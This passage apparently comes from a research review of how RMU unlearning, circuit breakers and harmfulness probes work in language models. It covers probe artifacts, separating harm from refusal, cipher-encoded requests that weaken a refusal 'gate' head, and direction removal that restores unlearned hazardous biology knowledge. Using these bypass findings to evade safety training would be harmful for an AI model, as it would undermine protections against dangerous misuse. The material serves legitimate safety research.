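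The methods differ in both loss and training data, so these comparisons can't show which of the two matters more. A few experiments have combined one method's loss with the other's kind of data:

| | Harmful replies in many categories | Hazardous biology |
|---|---|---|
| RMU loss | worked on Mistral-7B, failed to converge on Llama-3-8B | standard RMU |
| Circuit-breaker loss | standard circuit breakers | little effect on Llama-3.1-8B under a strict limit on damage |

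Using the same data on Mistral, Zou and colleagues got an average attack success rate of 2.8% with the RMU loss and 7.0% with the circuit-breaker loss. The RMU loss hurt conversational ability more, lowering the score on MT-Bench, a test of instruction-following, to 7.1, compared with 7.5 for circuit breakers. Resistance to these attacks therefore doesn't depend on the circuit-breaker loss, at least in this model.

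Sondej and Yang trained Llama-3.1-8B with the circuit-breaker loss on simple sentences stating the facts behind WMDP questions, and used general biology texts as the retain set. They stopped training once loss on Wikitext had risen by 0.1%, by which point accuracy had fallen by at most one percentage point. RMU had similar difficulty when Chen and colleagues used a retain set from the same field. Both losses seem to work poorly when the forget and retain sets share a subject.

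These results suggest that the training data influence the trigger at least as much as the choice of loss does. To check this, researchers could train one model with each of the four combinations of training data and loss, then compare their activations on the same misspelled, reworded and translated requests.

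## Whether models represent harmfulness apart from topic

RMU and circuit breakers can respond to harm only if the model's activations contain information about harmfulness distinct from subject and wording. The X-Boundary results suggest that activations contain some of this information, since better training data helped circuit breakers tell harmful requests from harmless questions that resemble them. Other researchers have looked for it directly in models without RMU or circuit breakers.

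### What a linear probe can learn

Their usual tool is a linear probe. From an activation $h$ it computes

$$
\text{score} = w \cdot h + b
$$

and labels the text harmful if the score is above zero. Training chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that best separate a set of harmful texts from a set of harmless ones. If the probe then works on new texts from the same two sources, the activations must contain something that distinguishes the sources. That need not be harm.

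Harmful and harmless instructions can differ in something as trivial as punctuation. Llorente-Saguer (2026) points out in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* that the harmful instructions in AdvBench, a widely used dataset, all end with a full stop. Instructions in Alpaca, a common source of harmless ones, mostly don't, so a classifier that looked only at the last character would separate the two datasets almost perfectly.

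A probe can also fit coincidental patterns, because each activation has thousands of numbers and the datasets are small. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, reports that probes for politically sensitive questions can reach 100% accuracy, but so can probes trained on shuffled labels. When tested on a political category left out of training, the probes trained on real labels kept an accuracy of 91–100%, while those trained on shuffled labels fell to chance.

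*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) applies a similar test to 18 datasets and four models. It measures AUC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, where 50% is chance. AUC was 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points lower on datasets left out of training than in ordinary testing. Another classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy.

### Harmless rewrites of harmful requests

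Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, examined what such probes learn. They used seven sets of harmful requests, including AdvBench and HarmBench, and four harmless sets, including Alpaca and Dolly. The models came from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families and had 4 to 72 billion parameters. The main probe read the last token's activation in the final layer.

Probe accuracy was above 98% on new examples from the training datasets but fell sharply on other datasets. A Llama-3.1-8B probe trained on Alpaca and ForbiddenQuestions recognised only 7.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 15.2% of those in AdvBench, but correctly labelled 94.2% of the examples in Dolly as harmless. It had apparently learned to recognise ForbiddenQuestions and labelled nearly everything else harmless.

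These accuracies depend on the probe's decision threshold. The probe might still have scored HarmBench higher than Dolly, with both below the threshold. This may partly explain why the accuracy losses on harmful datasets, 56 to 99 points, are so much larger than the drops in AUC in *When Benchmarks Lie*.

For a more controlled test, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length. For example, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. They then had GPT-4o rephrase these versions to remove the typical format of the original requests. The table gives the percentage accuracy of probes trained with Alpaca as the harmless set.

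| Model | Harmful dataset | Original test | Harmless rewrites | Rewrites, rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 98.6 | 24.5 | 90.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 99.3 | 21.0 | 98.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 99.5 | 36.5 | 100.0 |

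The probes labelled most of the harmless rewrites as harmful. Across four harmful datasets and two harmless ones, the rewrites lowered accuracy by 63 to 91 points. Rephrasing them restored most of the lost accuracy without making the content any less harmful. The probes therefore relied heavily on the format of the requests, which is distinct from both topic and harmfulness.

They also relied on trigger words. They wrongly flagged 40–80% of the harmless questions in XSTest, such as how to kill a Python process. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases, without a language model, scored 84–100% on the original datasets.

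Yet the models themselves were right 96.5–100% of the time when Wang and colleagues asked them directly whether prompts from Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench were safe. The comparison would be fairer if it included the harmless rewrites, because the models could also judge the original prompts by their format. Some rewrites are odd sentences because GPT-4o was told to use replacements that sound or look like the original words.

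### Separating harmfulness from refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found better evidence that models represent harm. They studied Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B, all chat models that had learned to refuse. The requests such models refuse are usually the harmful ones, so a probe may detect the coming refusal instead of the harm.

To separate the two, they looked at the model's mistakes, which were harmful requests it accepted and harmless ones it refused. They compared the activations for these with two averages, one for refused harmful requests and one for accepted harmless ones. They did this at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the chat markers that follow it.

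At the end of the request, the activations for harmful requests that the model accepted mostly resembled those for other harmful requests, and the activations for harmless requests that it refused resembled those for other harmless ones. At the end of the chat markers, the activations grouped by whether the model would refuse. Removing the chat markers lowered Llama-3's refusal rate on harmful requests from 96.0% to 58.9%.

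The refused harmless requests came from XSTest and contained words such as "strangle". They still fell among the harmless requests, which is some evidence that a request's position does not depend only on trigger words. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the average for harmless requests included other XSTest questions, which the refused ones may have resembled in style.

Zhao and colleagues then changed the activations to see what each signal does. They computed a "harmfulness direction" at the end of the request by subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. A similar subtraction at the end of the chat markers gave a "refusal direction". Adding either direction to the activations for harmless requests could make a model refuse.

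To distinguish the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, researchers added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm. The model was to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise, so recognising harm required an answer that sounded like agreement. With harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed many answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". With harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answers to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

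This is causal evidence that the first direction affects the model's judgment of harm and not just its willingness to answer. It doesn't show that the direction represents only harm, because adding a strong association with words such as "bomb" might also make a model say that a request could cause harm.

Harm and topic also overlap in these activations. Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction for each category of harm in Qwen2 and found that the directions differed. The direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for the other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal directions. A trigger based on one category's direction would transfer only partly to the others, much as Zou and colleagues found when they trained circuit breakers on one category at a time.

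### How both results can hold

A probe can fail completely even when the activations represent harm perfectly. Let $y$ be $1$ for a harmful request and $-1$ for a harmless one, and let $z$ be $1$ if the request has the format typical of the harmful dataset and $-1$ if not. Suppose the activation is

$$
h = y\,p + z\,q
$$

where the vectors $p$ and $q$ are at right angles. If every harmful training example has the harmful format and no harmless one does, then $y = z$ throughout, and the difference between the two averages points along $p + q$. A probe with these weights gives

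$$
(p + q) \cdot h = y\,\lVert p \rVert^2 + z\,\lVert q \rVert^2
$$

The probe is always right on the training data. On a harmless rewrite in the old format, $y = -1$ and $z = 1$, so the score is $\lVert q \rVert^2 - \lVert p \rVert^2$. If format affects the activations more than harmfulness does, the probe labels every such rewrite harmful, even though harmfulness can still be read from the activations along $p$. If both formats were equally common in each training set, the average difference would point along $p$ alone and the probe would always be right.

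Wang and colleagues show what a probe learns from badly matched data, while Zhao and colleagues show that the model has a usable signal of harmfulness. But that signal isn't easy to extract reliably. Zhao and colleagues built a detector of harmful requests from it, and they acknowledge that the detector can fail on requests unlike its training examples.

Llorente-Saguer got better results across datasets after removing the final punctuation. A direction fitted in each of 12 small models, using 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca examples, reached an average AUC of 98.2% on a test that included three datasets absent from training. It worked almost equally well in versions of the models whose refusal direction had been removed, which supports the view that models represent harm separately from refusal. However, these results may depend on the choice of datasets, because the new harmful datasets, like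 AdvBench, consist of direct requests.

The direction also depended on how Llorente-Saguer read the activations. Taking each activation's largest value across the prompt gave a direction about 73 degrees from the one given by the last token's activations in the same layer. Both directions distinguished harmful from harmless requests well, so a model may not have a single harmfulness direction.

A model may also represent the distinction more clearly when it is told to classify the input. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, gave three models such an instruction and then probed their activations. The instruction raised the probes' AUC on unseen datasets by up to about four points. In two of the models, the labels "A" and "B" worked as well as "malicious" and "benign". David and Fomin don't claim that their probes detect harmfulness. RMU training includes no such instruction,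 so any harm signal in the model could be weaker when it processes a virology paper than when it judges a request.

### A harm signal that doesn't reach refusal

A model can represent a request as harmful without this affecting its behaviour. In the Minionese experiments, probes could identify harmful requests in languages such as Swahili even when the model didn't refuse them. Frank traced part of the mechanism linking recognition to refusal in Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B, using harmful requests and politically censored subjects.

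Each attention layer has several heads, which copy information separately. In Qwen3-8B, a signal for sensitive content forms at layers 15 and 16, and a head in layer 17 reads it. Frank calls this head a gate because disabling it weakened most of the later heads that push the model towards refusal. The gate directly contributes less than 1% of the refusal signal, but it starts a process that several later heads carry out.

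When Frank put requests into a substitution cipher, the measured signal fell by 66% in Qwen3-8B, 88% in Phi-4-mini and 70% in Gemma-2-2B. The gate's influence also fell, by about 99% in Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B and 70% in Qwen3-8B. The models mostly tried to decode the text or treated it as a puzzle, and rarely refused.

Phi-4-mini refused none of the 120 requests when they were written in cipher, but it refused 58 of them when the gate's activation from the ordinary version of each request was copied in. An automatic rule counted these refusals, and no person checked them. The same test in Qwen3-8B produced no refusals, but Qwen had refused only 9 of the 120 requests in ordinary text.

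The models may still have represented the harmful content despite the weak signal. Frank measured activations along a fixed direction, and the content could appear along another direction or in a later layer. At layers 24 to 29 of Phi-4-mini, the signal rose above its level for harmless text, but this was too late to affect the gate at layer 13. Frank writes that deeper reconstruction of the meaning "remains unresolved", because the later signal could reflect cipher processing rather than understanding of the request.

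RMU may miss misspelled questions for a similar reason, and a later detector would help in both cases.

*SafeDepth* (2026) also distinguishes recognizing harmful intent from refusing to answer. A probe could detect harmful intent at intermediate layers, but skipping a single later layer sometimes changed a refusal into a harmful answer. This happened in only six combinations of prompt and layer, which is enough to show that such reversals are possible but not to estimate reliably how common they are.

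### Whether unlearning uses the refusal mechanism

If RMU worked by extending the model's existing refusals to new subjects, removing the refusal direction should restore the lost knowledge. An experiment posted on an online forum in 2026 tested this on six versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each made to unlearn hazardous biology by a different method.

The test worked properly in only one model, which was trained with a variant of RMU called ILU-RMU. Removing its refusal direction lowered refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 0%, but accuracy on WMDP biology didn't recover. The 95% confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 points. Removing a different direction, computed from hazardous biology prompts, raised accuracy from 34.3% to 57.9%, so the knowledge was still recoverable.

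Unlearning in this model apparently doesn't depend on refusal. In the standard RMU version, removing the refusal direction only partly stopped refusals, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same is true of that version. The experiment also doesn't test whether the trigger uses a harm signal, because models can represent harmfulness separately from refusal. A better test would be to remove a harmfulness direction from an RMU model and check whether the activations on hazardous questions return to normal.

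### Which layers carry the signal

In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) fitted a harm direction in every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and measured how far the activation at the last token of a prompt points along it. For harmful prompts, the value stays near zero up to about layer 8 and then rises steadily. They report the same pattern in Mistral-7B, the model Zephyr-7B was made from. The table compares layer 8 and the other layers with the layers each method uses, though the papers may number layers slightly differently.

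| What happens | Model | Layers | Total layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU changes weights | Zephyr-7B | 5–7 | 32 |
| Circuit breakers change weights | Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B | 0–20 | 32 |
| Circuit-breaker loss applies | Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B | 10 and 20 | 32 |
| Harm signal starts to rise | Llama-3.1-8B | about 8 | 32 |
| Harmfulness direction causes most refusals | Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B | 9 | 32 |
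| Harmfulness direction causes most refusals | Qwen2-7B | about 13 | 28 |
| Signal forms, then gate reads it | Qwen3-8B | 15–16, then 17 | 36 |

The layers that RMU trains in Zephyr-7B come just before the point where the signal for harmfulness becomes strong in similar models. Circuit breakers train layers on both sides of that point and apply their loss at layers where the signal should be available. It is therefore more plausible that circuit breakers respond to harmfulness than that RMU does.

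However, the boundary isn't sharp. Even when the value is near zero, small differences along a direction can still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Mohammad and Bayazıt also found that the signal starts at different layers for different kinds of prompts, from about layer 7 for jailbreaks to about layer 19 for social stereotypes. And the layer where adding a direction has the most effect may not be the layer where the information first appears.

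Early layers can distinguish the datasets. In Wang and colleagues' tests, probes on the first layer were 94–98% accurate on the training datasets but 23–33% accurate on AdvBench, which was not in their training data. Probes on the middle and final layers also failed on AdvBench, with 32–46% accuracy, so using later layers isn't enough to make a classifier learn harm, and the training data also matter.

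The training objective may also matter for some kinds of harm. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, tried to make four models less toxic. A loss like RMU's reduced toxicity by only 2–3%, while a loss that acted on a separate toxicity direction in each of several layers reduced it by 6–24%. In Llama-3.1-8B, these directions differed considerably between layers. Toxic language isn't the same as dangerous knowledge, but the result suggests that a model can represent a kind of harm that an RMU-style loss does little to reduce.

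RMU's training, like a probe's training on badly matched data, does little to make it pick out harm, even if layers 5 to 7 contain a signal for it. Most evidence for such a signal concerns the end of a user's request, whereas RMU trains on every token of scientific papers, which contain no requests. Circuit breakers train on requests and replies, so the evidence applies to them more directly.

Researchers could test whether RMU could have used a harm signal in Zephyr-7B by training a probe at layer 7 of the base model on pairs of passages that differ only in the speaker's purpose. If the probe worked on new topics, but $\delta(t)$ in the RMU model was the same for both passages in a pair, the signal would be present where RMU acts but would not trigger the corruption.
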